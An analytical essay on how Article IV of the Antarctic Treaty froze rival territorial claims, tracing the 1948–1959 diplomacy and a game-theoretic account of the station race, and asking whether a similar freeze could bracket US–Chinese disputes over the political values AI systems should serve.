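# The Antarctic Treaty's freeze on territorial claims as a model for setting aside value disputes in AI agreements

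## The rival claims to Antarctica and the dispute over AI values

States have governed Antarctica under the Antarctic Treaty since 1961. Twelve countries signed it in Washington on 1 December 1959, all of which had scientists working in the region during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of coordinated observation. According to the Antarctic Treaty Secretariat's *The Antarctic Treaty*, the main terms require the parties to use the continent only for peaceful purposes, keep every station open to inspection and share their scientific results. The parties agreed to these terms without settling who owns Antarctica, which they disputed in 1959 and still dispute.

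Agreements about artificial intelligence seem to face a similar obstacle. Governments with opposed political systems may share an interest in preventing accidents with powerful AI, or in testing it before release, and still disagree about which political values AI systems should serve. An AI pact, meaning any agreement between states, binding or not, on the development, testing or use of advanced AI, would have to resolve that disagreement or bracket it. Philosophers and lawyers say that parties bracket a dispute when they agree on related matters but leave the dispute unresolved and every party's position on it intact.

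### Seven claims and one empty sector

Seven states, known as claimant states, assert sovereignty over part of Antarctica. Most of their claims are sectors, wedges between two lines of longitude that narrow towards the South Pole. The idea came from the Arctic. Wilson explains in *National Interests and Claims in the Antarctic* that the Canadian senator Pascal Poirier had argued that a country with territory extending towards the pole has a right to all the land up to it. The dates below mark each state's first formal claim or, for Argentina, its first claim to a whole sector. Several governments later adjusted their limits.

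| Claimant state | Sector | Date |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 20°W to 80°W | 1908 |
| New Zealand | 160°E to 150°W | 1923 |
| France | 136°E to 142°E | 1924 |
| Australia | 45°E to 160°E, except the French sector | 1933 |
| Norway | 20°W to 45°E | 1939 |
| Chile | 53°W to 90°W | 1940 |
| Argentina | 25°W to 74°W | 1942 |
| None | 90°W to 150°W | |

Four of the seven had no rival claimant in their sectors. The trouble lay in the quarter that faces South America, where, as Hayton (1960), in *The Antarctic Settlement of 1959*, observed, the British claim took in the whole of the Argentine one and all but the westernmost ten degrees of the Chilean one. Between 53° and 74° west, three states claimed the same ground. Most of the Antarctic Peninsula lies there, the warmest part of the continent and the easiest to reach. The rivals did not even share a name for it: the British called it Graham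 Land, the Argentines Tierra San Martín and the Chileans Tierra O'Higgins. (Americans, who claimed nothing, called it the Palmer Peninsula.)

Nobody had claimed the wedge from 90° to 150° west, most of it an inaccessible plateau called Marie Byrd Land. The claimants would have liked the United States to take it because, as Hayton noted, an American sector would have meant at least tacit acceptance of the sector principle, which would have helped every other claimant.

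### The states that claimed nothing

The United States had the means to claim much of Antarctica but chose not to. In 1924, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes took the position that discovery gives no valid title unless settlement follows, and nobody could settle Antarctica. *One century of US policy toward Antarctica* (Muntean, 2025) shows that from 1934, American diplomats also rejected other countries' claims and, in the same correspondence, reserved whatever rights the United States or its citizens might have, without specifying them.

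While holding this public position, the United States spent about two decades preparing a claim that it never made. In 1938 Secretary of State Cordell Hull advised the explorer Lincoln Ellsworth to assert claims as a private citizen, including in sectors that other states had already claimed, but refused to put the advice in writing. The next year, in a letter that Wilson says stayed secret for many years, President Roosevelt authorized members of a government expedition to drop written claims from aeroplanes and leave them in cairns. A policy paper in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1955–1957* still described a formal claim to portions of the continent as desirable on balance. According to Wilson, the United States hesitated because claiming only the unclaimed sector would have looked like giving up American rights everywhere else, while claiming the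 better land that Americans had explored would have started a quarrel with friendly countries.

The Soviet Union took a similar position. In 1939 it refused to recognize a Norwegian claim to an island that a Russian expedition under Fabian Gottlieb von Bellingshausen had discovered, and it later declared that it would not accept as legal any Antarctic regime drawn up without its participation. Each superpower thus reserved what diplomats call a basis of claim, meaning the grounds for a possible future claim, without making a claim. By the end of the 1950s the Soviet Union also had stations in Antarctica to support its position, and all its Geophysical Year stations stood in the sector that Australia claimed.

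The other three signatories, Belgium, Japan and South Africa, claimed nothing. Japan had renounced any Antarctic title in its 1951 peace treaty.

Even where no other claimant wanted the same territory, the seven claimant states could not count on non-claimant countries to recognize their claims. Only New Zealand, the United Kingdom, France and Norway accept Australia's claim, the largest.

### Why the rivals kept building

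The three states claiming the Peninsula disagreed about who owned it and about what gives a state title to land. Britain relied on discoveries and annexations by its sailors between 1675 and 1843, and on its government of the area since then through whaling licences, royalties, magistrates and postage stamps. Chile traced its title to Spain, particularly to a grant that Charles V is said to have made in 1539, covering everything from the Strait of Magellan to the pole. It also argued that the Peninsula is a geological continuation of the Andes. Argentina too claimed an inheritance from Spain, but its strongest argument was a weather station on Laurie Island in the South Orkneys, which it took over from a Scottish expedition in 1904 and has staffed ever since.

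International law gave all the rival claimants reasons to act. In an application printed in the International Court of Justice's *Antarctica Cases* (1955), Britain argued that earlier judgments had made the actual display and exercise of state authority the main test of sovereignty. If that is right, a state strengthens its claim by putting up a hut or swearing in a magistrate, and weakens it by staying silent when a rival does so. Britain cited Argentina's failure to object when Britain published its claim in 1908 as evidence that Argentina had accepted it.

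So each claimant felt it had to answer a rival's flag with a protest or a flag of its own. In 1942 the crew of an Argentine naval transport painted their national colours on a disused whaling factory on Deception Island, off the Peninsula. A party from a British warship painted over them the next January, and the Argentines returned and repainted them. Britain opened permanent bases in 1944. Argentina and Chile followed in 1947, and one of the new Argentine bases stood four miles from a British one.

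In the same application, Britain argued that once a dispute has taken definite shape, a court should judge the parties' rights as they stood at that date and disregard anything either does later to improve its position. Britain placed that date around 1926 for the South Orkneys and 1937 for the rest. This rule would have stopped the contest by removing the reward for building, but only if everyone accepted it. Britain had chosen dates that suited its own case, and it also kept building.

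### Hope Bay and The Hague

From 1949 the three governments tried to contain the risk by exchanging notes each year. They said that they foresaw no need to send warships south of the 60th parallel for military purposes in the coming season, but the notes did not cover the parties on shore.

On 1 February 1952 the British survey ship *John Biscoe* landed a civilian party at Hope Bay, on the northern tip of the Antarctic Peninsula, to rebuild a base that had burned down in 1948. An Argentine party had set up a few hundred metres away. The Argentines fired a machine gun over the heads of the British, who went back to their ship. Sir Miles Clifford, the governor of the Falkland Islands, telegraphed London that "this presumably constitutes an act of war", as quoted in History Today's *A Cold War*.

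The British government's public account was calmer. According to Hansard (1952), Anthony Nutting, a junior Foreign Office minister, told the House of Commons that an Argentine party had forced the British to re-embark, that Buenos Aires had immediately explained that its commander had acted in error, and that Britain had protested and re-established the base. He did not mention gunfire, but the full title of the Falklands government's account, *Government House, Stanley, Falkland Islands, report of incident*, records that the Argentines' shots went over the British as they came ashore. Clifford had gone to the bay in a frigate with marines aboard, and the Argentines had withdrawn. A year later, British marines landed on Deception Island, took two Argentine sailors prisoner and destroyed an Argentine and a Chilean base.

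The dispute may have been more dangerous than Wilson suggests. He thought the incidents on Deception Island were mostly a formality, and mentions football matches and toasts between the bases. He may well be right about the men on the ice. But the governor who wrote of war and then sailed south with marines was serious, and the apology from Buenos Aires does not show that the next commander would also have aimed high.

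Britain also tried the courts. Harold Macmillan, the foreign secretary, said in a parliamentary answer, printed in Hansard as *Falkland Islands Dependencies*, that Britain had invited Argentina and Chile several times to go to the International Court of Justice and had offered arbitration as an alternative in December 1954. With no reply by the end of April, Britain applied to the Court alone. According to the Court's overview of the two cases, *Antarctica (United Kingdom v. Argentina)*, Britain filed on 4 May 1955 and accused Argentina of "a policy of usurpation". The Court can decide a dispute between states only if both consent. Chile replied in July that the Court had no jurisdiction, Argentina refused in August, and on 16 March 1956 the judges removed both cases from their list without hearing arguments on who owned the territory.

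According to Wilson, Argentina and Chile both told the Court that they would not put national territory before a foreign body. He thinks Britain expected these refusals and wanted them on the record. Macmillan came close to saying so when he observed that Britain would at least have placed its grounds before world opinion. A judgment could have settled Britain's dispute with each country, but not the overlap between the Argentine and Chilean claims or the refusal of the United States and the Soviet Union to recognize any claim, since neither issue was before the Court.

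Three years after the Court struck out the cases, the same states signed the treaty, which freezes territorial claims. No party gives up its position on Antarctic territory, and nothing anyone does under the treaty strengthens or weakens that position. Argentina can still regard Hope Bay as Argentine and Britain can still regard it as British, but a new hut there strengthens neither claim.

### The dispute over AI values

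A value dispute over AI is a disagreement between states about which political values AI systems should serve, for example on free speech, state authority and individual rights. Officials in Beijing and Washington have put parts of this disagreement in writing.

China's position appears in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses such a service to uphold "core socialist values". These are twelve official values that include democracy, freedom and the rule of law, so a foreign reader would learn more about the disagreement from the prohibitions that follow. Services may not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harms the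 country's image or undermines national unity. Other prohibitions in the article, such as those on promoting terrorism and ethnic hatred, would cause less argument abroad. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and companies whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator.

In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models (the systems behind chatbots) whose developers follow two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which requires it not to slant its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", and the order's example is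 diversity, equity and inclusion. The order has a domestic target and does not restrict what companies sell to private customers. But the US government is still declaring which values should stay out of an AI system, and an official in Beijing could fairly call its choice of example ideological.

In the third text, its AI Action Plan, also of July 2025, the White House told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Department of Commerce, to evaluate advanced Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party "talking points and censorship". That September the center published its evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that they repeated four times as many party narratives it considered inaccurate and misleading as the American models it used for comparison. The American models repeated some too, and a US government body decided which statements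 counted as misleading. Any neutral referee would uphold some of those judgments, because whether an event took place is a question of fact, but others would be harder to settle.

All three were current policy at the end of 2025. The Chinese measures are called interim but have no expiry date. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write the US order into their contracts, but any president can revoke such an order, as Trump did with his predecessor's main order on AI. The testing of Chinese models rests on a policy plan, which is even easier to drop.

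These texts do not formally conflict, since China's rules cover services inside China and the US order covers what the federal government buys. They conflict in practice when models cross borders. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, along with whatever their developers did to satisfy the regulator at home. The two governments' positions overlap here, much as rival territorial claims overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula. In Antarctica, the parties could list one another's positions on a single page and name the acts that would no longer strengthen them. What conditions would let governments set aside their dispute over AI values in the same way?

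## How the United States, the Soviet Union and the claimants reached agreement, 1948–1959

By July 1948, eleven years before they signed the treaty, diplomats had a plan for setting aside the Antarctic claims. The same governments let the plan lapse in the early 1950s but accepted a version of it in 1959, so its merits alone cannot explain the agreement. The main change in between was the Soviet Union's arrival in Antarctica.

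### Two American plans and a Chilean one

By 1948 the quarrel between Britain, Argentina and Chile over the Antarctic Peninsula had become an embarrassment in Washington, because all three were American allies. Argentina and Chile suggested that the Rio Treaty, a mutual defence pact of 1947, might oblige the United States to help them against British threats in Antarctica. According to Klotz's *America on the Ice* (1990), the United States wanted to end the quarrel and keep the Soviet Union out. The Defense Department cared most about the second aim, because if an enemy closed the Panama Canal in wartime, ships passing between the Atlantic and the Pacific would have to sail between South America and the Peninsula.

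The State Department's first plan was a United Nations trusteeship, under which the seven claimant states and the United States would administer the continent for the UN. Officials admitted that the UN had created trusteeships "for the development of peoples, not penguins", but found nothing in its charter against the idea. Britain objected that involving the UN would bring in the Soviet Union. Under the second plan, a condominium, the same eight states would pool their claims and hold them jointly, without the UN.

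Historians disagree about the order of events. In *Frozen Empires*, a history based on British, Argentine, Chilean and American archives, Howkins (2008) writes that Washington circulated the trusteeship plan in August 1948 and the condominium plan shortly afterwards. Klotz writes that British objections ended the trusteeship plan before Argentina and Chile received any proposal. Klotz's order fits better with a Foreign Office statement, printed in *Territorial Claims in the Antarctic* (1949), that Britain had accepted the American proposals of August in principle, since Britain never accepted trusteeship.

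Both plans required the claimants to give up their separate claims, and most of them refused. New Zealand was willing to talk, but Chile was not. In *The Ambassador in Chile (Bowers) to the Secretary of State*, Bowers (1948) reported that, according to the Chilean foreign minister, no Chilean government could abandon its claim without a serious collision with public opinion. Chile also argued that Antarctica stood in the same relation to it as Spitsbergen did to Norway, which eventually gained that Arctic archipelago after joint rule failed. In March 1949, according to *Memorandum of Conversation* (Hulley, 1949), the State Department official Hulley told a British diplomat that only strong American pressure could save the plan, and that he did not think such pressure justified.

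Chile had meanwhile offered an alternative, written by Julio Escudero Guzmán, a professor and former legal adviser to the Chilean foreign ministry. He presented it to a visiting American diplomat, Caspar Green, in July 1948. The interested states would jointly declare existing legal rights frozen for five or ten years, and during that time they would do research in Antarctica without affecting sovereignty. In its formal note of October, Chile proposed that new bases and expeditions should not strengthen anyone's future claims. Diplomats called the proposal a modus vivendi, an arrangement that opponents keep because it suits their interests, without agreeing on principles.

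The freeze suited Chile's interests. Howkins found an April 1948 letter in which the Chilean defence minister complained that the first two bases had cost over ten million pesos, and that Argentina and Britain could afford to build faster. Escudero had long advised against a race for bases because he thought Chile's strongest arguments were its historic titles. A freeze would preserve those titles and stop richer rivals from building up evidence that Chile could least afford to match.

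At first, American officials replied that the Chilean formula would only prolong the problem. After the condominium proposal failed, they took the Chilean text as their basis. Hulley nevertheless told a British diplomat that he doubted whether Washington would want a moratorium on claims, and that the United States might announce its own claims that year. In January 1950, the State Department gave Chile a revised draft, as Hulley had recommended in *Memorandum by the Officer in Charge* (1950). The Americans had already altered the draft to meet British comments, and Hulley warned his colleagues not to let the Chileans know.

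According to Moore's *Thirty-Seven Degrees Frigid*, an article on US-Chilean relations, all the governments involved wanted to exclude the Soviet Union, and they had made no substantial progress toward an agreement by the time the International Geophysical Year gave the Soviets a legitimate presence in Antarctica.

### Undertakings about warships and a memorandum from Moscow

Britain, Argentina and Chile, the three rivals on the Peninsula, reached a smaller agreement. On 8 November 1948 the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, suggested to his Argentine counterpart that both countries avoid naval displays south of 60° south, and Chile joined in. Chile also wanted the agreement to rule out new bases. Douglas (1948), the American ambassador in London, reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* that Britain refused because a standstill on bases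 might look like British recognition that the existing Argentine and Chilean ones were lawful.

Britain's worry applies to any freeze, because if a state's silence can count against it in a later lawsuit, so can its agreement to stop competing. Lawyers deal with this by writing a non-prejudice clause, which says that signing or complying does not count for or against any party's legal position. The three governments did not include one in the notes about warships that they exchanged each year from January 1949 until 1959. Those notes made an exception for routine movements and committed the governments only for the coming season.

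The Soviet Union had no part in any of this, and on 7 June 1950 it objected in a memorandum to the United States and six of the seven claimants (*The Soviet Memorandum on the Antarctic, 1950*, 1950). It did not send the memorandum to Chile, with which it had no diplomatic relations. It based its right to take part on the voyages of Bellingshausen and Lazarev, on its whaling fleet (nine-tenths of the world's whale catch came from Antarctic waters) and on the value of Antarctic weather observations to the northern hemisphere. It also offered to examine any proposal from the other governments.

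The United States did not reply. Four years later, in 1954, President Eisenhower still agreed with his advisers that the Soviets should not take part in negotiations over Antarctica. In the same decision he declined to announce an American claim and approved permanent bases and regular expeditions "for scientific purposes only". American scientists would need them for the Geophysical Year.

### The scientists' understanding of 1955

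The International Geophysical Year ran from July 1957 to December 1958, which its organisers chose to coincide with a peak in sunspot activity. American and British scientists proposed it because they wanted to use new instruments, including rockets, to measure the Earth and its atmosphere from many places at once. Sixty-seven countries took part, and twelve of them worked in Antarctica, at 60 stations by Klotz's count.

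Governments funded the programme partly for political reasons. Howkins quotes an American admiral who wanted to see what resources the scientists found before Washington decided on a claim, and he shows that some British officials also regarded the programme as an economic survey. Others in London hoped that impressive research would strengthen Britain's claim. Argentina and Chile feared that free access for foreign scientists would undermine theirs. A Chilean general, Cañas, warned his country's Antarctic commission that the scientific meeting concealed a political process, but argued for attending because he thought staying away would be worse.

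The meeting took place in Paris in July 1955, after Chile had asked for and received more time to prepare its programme. The chairman, the French colonel Georges Laclavère, opened it by saying that the Soviet Union would send an expedition. Three days later the Soviet delegate, Vladimir Belousov, arrived and announced a base at the South Pole, where the Americans already planned to build. A Chilean delegate remembered the silence in the room. Belousov quickly switched to the Pole of Relative Inaccessibility, the point in Antarctica farthest from any ocean.

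Argentina and Chile then proposed a motion that the research should have no implications for sovereignty. Laclavère refused it at first because he thought even such a motion would bring politics into a scientific body. The two delegations insisted, and the other Western delegates came to support the motion because they feared that Moscow might use its new stations to support a claim. The delegates called the result a gentlemen's agreement.

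Howkins disputes several popular histories that treat this episode as a victory of science over politics, and the sequence of events supports him. The two governments that most distrusted the programme proposed the understanding and sent the only professional diplomats at the conference. Chile had offered Washington the same principle in 1948. The scientists provided a setting in which governments could accept it without a treaty and without the Soviet Union having to ask permission to come.

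The understanding held for the length of the programme, but it did not change what anyone wanted. Claimant states put their stations inside their own sectors, and the United States built one at the South Pole, where the sectors meet, which gave it a foothold in nearly all of them. Klotz points out that the research also potentially worsened the legal contest. Until then, a state could at best argue effective occupation of the Peninsula. By working on the continent for long periods, the participants showed that they could occupy other parts too, which put them in a better position to press claims.

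The Soviet Union then announced that it would stay in Antarctica after the programme ended. The scientists extended their work for a year under another name, largely to preserve the understanding, but it would eventually need a replacement.

India added to the pressure. In February 1956 its representative at the United Nations, Arthur Lall, asked the General Assembly to discuss Antarctica and told Commonwealth colleagues that trusteeship was a possible outcome. British officials were furious, partly because a UN debate would give the Soviets an opening. India withdrew the item, raised it again in 1958 and withdrew it again after meeting opposition. Any country already active in Antarctica could see that the much larger General Assembly might take up the matter if the twelve did not settle it among themselves.

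### Washington invites Moscow

At the start of 1958, standing directives still told American officials both to claim the unclaimed sector and to consider an international regime. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) records a meeting on 10 January at which Ambassador Paul Daniels, the department's adviser on Antarctica, argued that an international regime would avoid the sovereignty question and guarantee access to the whole continent. Admiral Burke of the Navy worried that the United States might be "building a house on someone else's lot", since it was spending heavily at McMurdo, in New Zealand's sector. He suggested that Australia, New Zealand and the United States jointly assert sovereignty over the areas each of them claimed. One question at the meeting was whether the Soviet Union would be easier to control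 inside an international regime or outside it.

The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica* estimated how Moscow would respond to a conference if the United States made a territorial claim and if it did not. Eisenhower decided to make no claim and to invite the Soviets, despite the concerns of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Muntean quotes the argument that persuaded him, which was that the Russians were already in Antarctica and excluding them would not make them leave.

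On 2 May 1958 the United States invited the other eleven countries with Antarctic programmes to negotiate a treaty. Under its proposal, nobody would have to renounce historic rights or claims, nobody would acquire new ones, and the legal position would remain "frozen" for as long as the treaty lasted. The proposal revived Escudero's terms, but it included the Soviet Union and was intended to last longer. The United States also repeated that it reserved all its rights in Antarctica, including the right to make a claim. This was a threat, because a government that refused to negotiate might face an American claim instead.

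### Sixty meetings and a conference

In June 1958, delegates from the twelve countries began meeting privately once or twice a week at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington. Klotz puts the total at about sixty sessions. Because the meetings were secret, historians have relied on government files and on private papers, such as those of Admiral Dufek, the Pentagon's Antarctic projects officer. Beck (1985) used these sources to follow the talks in *Preparatory meetings for the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59*.

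Progress was slow at first because the Soviet delegates insisted on discussing only procedure. Daniels kept circulating draft articles, and in November 1958 the American delegation tabled a set that included an article on rights and claims. The Soviets were cool towards it. They began to soften on 28 April 1959, when Yuri Filippov of the Soviet embassy called on Daniels. On 11 May the ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, went through the treaty point by point with Daniels over lunch. Daniels's own account, the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Soviet Embassy, Washington, May 11, 1959* (1959), records that Menshikov spoke of a misunderstanding over the claims article and that the two men argued its merits. The Russians became willing to look for a formula, and Daniels thought this was because they had noticed how similar the two countries' positions were.

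The American and Soviet positions were similar. Neither government had made a claim or recognized anyone else's, and each had reserved a basis of claim. An article that protected the claims of the seven claimant states would also have to protect the right of others to reject them, as well as any claim the Soviet Union might later make based on Bellingshausen's voyage. After two more meetings that week, Daniels concluded that the superpowers still disagreed on only two points: which other states could join the treaty, and how the parties would settle disputes about it. On 13 May, at the forty-sixth preparatory meeting, all twelve governments agreed to hold the conference in October.

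The conference ran from 15 October to 1 December 1959, soon after Nikita Khrushchev's visit to the United States had eased relations between the superpowers. Time's *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* reported that the chief Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, repeated the American secretary of state's plea to keep Antarctica out of political conflict. The difficulties came from the southern hemisphere, where Argentina and Chile wanted a treaty that would last only ten years. They accepted a compromise under which the treaty has no expiry date, but after thirty years any party with a say in decisions may call a conference to review it. Klotz gives this rule correctly, while some accounts mistakenly describe it as a thirty-year term.

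Four days into the conference, Argentina surprised the other delegations again by proposing to ban every nuclear explosion, including "peaceful" ones for research or industry. The delegations had already agreed to ban nuclear weapons and weapons tests. According to the historian Musto in Americas Quarterly, Argentine diplomats cited public fear of fallout, while the Americans suspected supporters of the opposition of trying to embarrass President Frondizi, who had seemed to accept peaceful explosions. The other southern delegations backed Argentina, and New Zealand added a ban on dispersing radioactive waste.

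*Cold Calculations* reports that the United States resisted the ban on nuclear explosions more than any other government, and that the Soviet position changed so often that it endangered the treaty. American officials believed that nuclear explosions might one day help to explore the continent. Moore's *Particular generalisation* (2008) connects the ban with the anti-nuclear movement of the period and argues that American policy was less enlightened than its reputation. The ban was the last issue the conference settled. The United States gave way because it wanted the treaty more than it wanted to keep the option of nuclear explosions. Argentina, whose diplomats had attended reluctantly, obtained one of the treaty's firmest prohibitions.

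### What each government wanted, feared and gave up

The State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, part of the instructions to the American delegation, had set out the minimum terms. The United States would sign only if the seven claimants and the Soviet Union all signed too, and only if the treaty kept Antarctica peaceful, let the United States inspect everyone's activities, guaranteed free research and froze the legal position on claims. American officials feared Soviet missiles or submarines in the far south, another crisis among their allies, and communist China gaining a foothold there outside any rules.

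In return, the United States gave up peaceful nuclear explosions and the chance to announce a claim while the treaty lasted. *A 'sort' of self-denial* (2009), an article on American policy in the 1950s, shows that many officials considered a formal claim the more important goal and regretted losing it. They also had to give up their original aim of excluding the Soviet Union.

The Soviet Union most wanted to take part, as it had demanded in 1950. It feared a settlement among Western states that would leave its stations on somebody else's territory. It obtained an equal vote and an article under which it recognized no claims, but it gave up the option of making one and accepted foreign inspection of its bases. Two points were still open in May 1959: who could join and how to settle disputes. Menshikov had wanted to let other interested countries join, whereas the Americans wanted to keep out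 communist governments that they did not recognize. The treaty lets any member of the United Nations join, but other states need the agreement of all the parties with a vote. East Germany joined in 1974, the year after it entered the UN. Washington gave up its hope of sending disputes to the International Court of Justice without each side's consent. Under the treaty the Court can hear a dispute only if all the parties to it consent, a rule that Argentina and Chile, which had refused to face Britain there in 1955, could also accept.

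Argentina wanted recognition as the owner of its sector and feared that an international conference would treat its sovereignty as negotiable. The freeze kept its claim intact, but continuing to run its Laurie Island weather station would no longer strengthen its title. Argentina sought a ten-year limit, which would have shortened this restriction.

Chile shared Argentina's fear, and also worried about Soviet bases moving towards the Peninsula. In 1955 a Chilean diplomat in Paris had written home that the great powers were taking possession of Antarctica in the name of science. But Chile had proposed the freeze, and gave up less by accepting it, since it had little chance of winning a competition over bases or laboratories.

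The Soviet presence affected Australia most directly because Soviet scientists had built research stations in its sector. Australia feared that these might become military stations. In 1957, according to the U.S. State Department, Australia, New Zealand and Britain seemed to want the United States to claim the unclaimed wedge, which would have added another friendly claimant. The treaty ended that prospect and required Australia to leave the Soviet stations alone and open the rest of its sector to scientists from any country. In exchange, Australia received a promise that nobody would arm the continent, and it kept its claim, which it could not have enforced against a superpower.

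Britain had also reconsidered its position. Howkins argues that the scientific results persuaded British officials that exclusive ownership of the Peninsula was not worth the money and the quarrels, and that they hoped to keep their influence through a treaty. This helps explain why Britain accepted a standstill on claims a decade after it refused one on bases in 1948.

### Why the superpowers agreed

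American leadership is the easiest explanation to document, because the Americans issued the invitation, wrote the drafts and kept the records, but it cannot be the whole answer. Reynolds's *History of United States Policy in Antarctica* (1963) gives most of the credit to Daniels and his consultations with other governments between 1957 and 1959. Reynolds was a State Department historian praising a State Department ambassador, but Daniels does seem to have been patient and skilful. However, the United States had also led in 1948, with better-placed allies and no Soviet stations in Antarctica, and had obtained nothing. In 1959 it had to accept the nuclear ban and drop compulsory jurisdiction.

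The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58 showed that countries could operate in Antarctica for eighteen months and keep a promise not to count that activity towards territorial claims. It gave the diplomats in Washington a tested example to copy. Its larger effect on the negotiations was perhaps to put the Soviet Union on the continent with stations it meant to keep. Until then, Western governments could imagine a settlement without Moscow and had no need to find terms it would accept. The end of the programme also set a deadline, after which the informal understanding would lapse and all the countries involved would have better evidence of occupation to support a claim.

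But the stations and the deadline would not have produced a treaty if the two superpowers had wanted incompatible things. Each mainly wanted to stop the other from arming or owning Antarctica, and neither had citizens there who expected it to defend a border. Their legal positions were almost the same, so one article could protect both. The best evidence for shared interest is the Soviet shift in the spring of 1959, when Filippov and Menshikov began to discuss the American draft, which had been before the negotiators for five months, as something that might serve them too. But this account comes from Daniels, who attributed the change to his hosts recognizing an argument he had been making himself. Khrushchev's wish for better relations that year may have mattered as much.

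Escudero had supplied the wording for a freeze in 1948, but on this reading governments could not use it until each had concluded that it could neither exclude its main rival nor gain much by outbuilding it. The United States and China are much closer to the first conclusion about AI than to the second. Neither can entirely prevent the other from developing advanced systems, but both still act as though getting ahead would be worth a great deal.

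## How Article IV freezes the claims

Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, freezes the parties' legal positions on territory in two paragraphs. Under paragraph 1, signing the treaty changes no party's position. Under paragraph 2, nothing that states do in Antarctica while the treaty is in force changes it either. Before 1959, a state could weaken its claim by signing an agreement or by doing nothing while a rival built on the territory it claimed, so the claimants needed protection against both.

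### Why a hut could win territory

Discovery gave a state only an inchoate (incomplete) title, which it had to complete within a reasonable time by occupying the place. To argue that they had occupied enough, the claimants relied on a few international rulings, which Beck (1994) lists in *Who Owns Antarctica?* In one, from 1928, the arbitrator Max Huber had to decide whether the Netherlands or the United States owned the island of Palmas. He accepted that no state can exercise authority at every moment on every point of its territory, and that a state needs to exercise less authority over an uninhabited place.

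In 1933 the Permanent Court of International Justice decided between Danish and Norwegian claims to Eastern Greenland. Arpi, McGee and colleagues, in *Legal Analysis of the Argentine and Australian Titles to Territory in Antarctica*, quote the judges' remark that tribunals had often accepted very little actual exercise of authority, provided the other state could not make out a better claim. Because this test compared rivals instead of requiring a fixed amount of activity, it encouraged each state to keep doing more than the other. Appointing a magistrate who never left the Falkland Islands might be enough while nobody else had done more, but it looked weak once a rival had men living in the disputed area all year.

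Beck shows that claimants relied on occasional visits and whaling licences in the 1920s but regarded a permanent base as essential by the early 1940s. The British government concluded that it urgently needed stations "in actual possession" at selected points. In 1957 the American journalist Walter Sullivan, whom Beck quotes, found it absurd that the claimants had postmasters with no mail to handle and magistrates with no cases to try.

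States without territorial claims also had to be careful. American expeditions did not ask a claimant's permission to enter its sector or open a wireless office there, because a request might later count as recognition of the claim.

### The station race in numbers

A game with invented figures shows why the claimants could not stop building. Two states, A and B, claim the same ground. A station costs 3. If only one state builds, it wins 5 units of title from the other, so it gains 2 overall and its rival loses 5. If both build, the gains cancel and each loses 3. The table lists A's result first.

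| Who builds | Before the treaty | Under Article IV |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only A | 2, −5 | −3, 0 |
| Only B | −5, 2 | 0, −3 |
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 |

Before the treaty, if A expects B to stay at home, A gets 2 by building and 0 by not building. If A expects B to build, A gets −3 by building and −5 by not building. A therefore builds in either case, and so does B. Both end up with −3, although each would have got 0 if both had stayed at home. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and states can end up in it without being greedy or badly informed. The cost of 3 is a heavier burden for a poorer state, such as Chile in 1948, than for a richer one.

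A mutual promise not to build would not have solved the problem. Each side could still have gained 2 by breaking the promise while the other kept it, and Britain feared in 1948 that making the promise might damage its title. A ban on stations would also have stopped the weather reports and research that all the governments wanted. With an exception for science, each government would have had to guess whether the other's new hut was really for research.

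Article IV leaves every state free to build stations, but a station no longer wins title to territory. A state that builds alone to win title therefore spends 3 and gains nothing, while a rival that doesn't build loses nothing. For a state seeking title, not building is now the better choice whatever the other side does, and nobody has to find out why a station exists.

Article IV worked because the advantage states were competing for was a legal one. A hut was useful as evidence of ownership only if courts and other governments later gave it weight, and those governments could agree to give it none. A lead in AI is useful to a state whether or not other governments recognize it, so the clause would need adapting for an AI pact.

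### Paragraph 2: acts that count for nothing

Under the first sentence of paragraph 2, acts that take place while the treaty is in force cannot be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying" a claim, and they create no rights of sovereignty. The word "supporting" prevents Argentina from strengthening its title by staffing Laurie Island for another sixty years. "Asserting" prevented the Soviet Union from turning research done in Australia's sector after the treaty into a claim of its own. "Denying" protects a state that does nothing. If Britain closes a base, Argentina cannot cite the closure as evidence that Britain gave up its claim, and if Australia leaves foreign stations alone, its tolerance does not count as consent. Beck points out that a claimant can therefore keep its claim without the expense of governing the territory.

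The rule resembles the cut-off that Britain asked the International Court to apply in 1955, but the treaty uses the same date for everyone. Beck writes that the legal clock stopped on 23 June 1961, when Argentina, Australia and Chile completed the twelve ratifications and the treaty came into force.

Paragraph 2 does not cover what states did during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58 or in the eighteen months between signature and entry into force, because both periods came before the treaty took effect. For the stations built during the Geophysical Year, a government could appeal only to the scientists' gentlemen's agreement of 1955.

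The second sentence of paragraph 2 bars any new claim, and any enlargement of an existing one, while the treaty is in force. The first sentence keeps new acts from creating rights, but without the second, the United States could still have announced a claim based entirely on old acts, such as Lincoln Ellsworth's flights in the 1930s. The second sentence also keeps the wedge between 90° and 150° west unclaimed.

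It can be hard to tell what counts as an "enlargement" of a claim. When Norway made its claim in 1939, it left the northern and southern limits undefined because it did not want to endorse the sector principle in the Arctic. Fixing a southern limit at the pole now could be read as enlarging the claim or as only describing it. Arpi and colleagues note that a Norwegian white paper of 2015 seemed to accept that the claim fits the sector principle, and that the other claimants have apparently kept silent. Under paragraph 2, their silence should not weaken their own claims.

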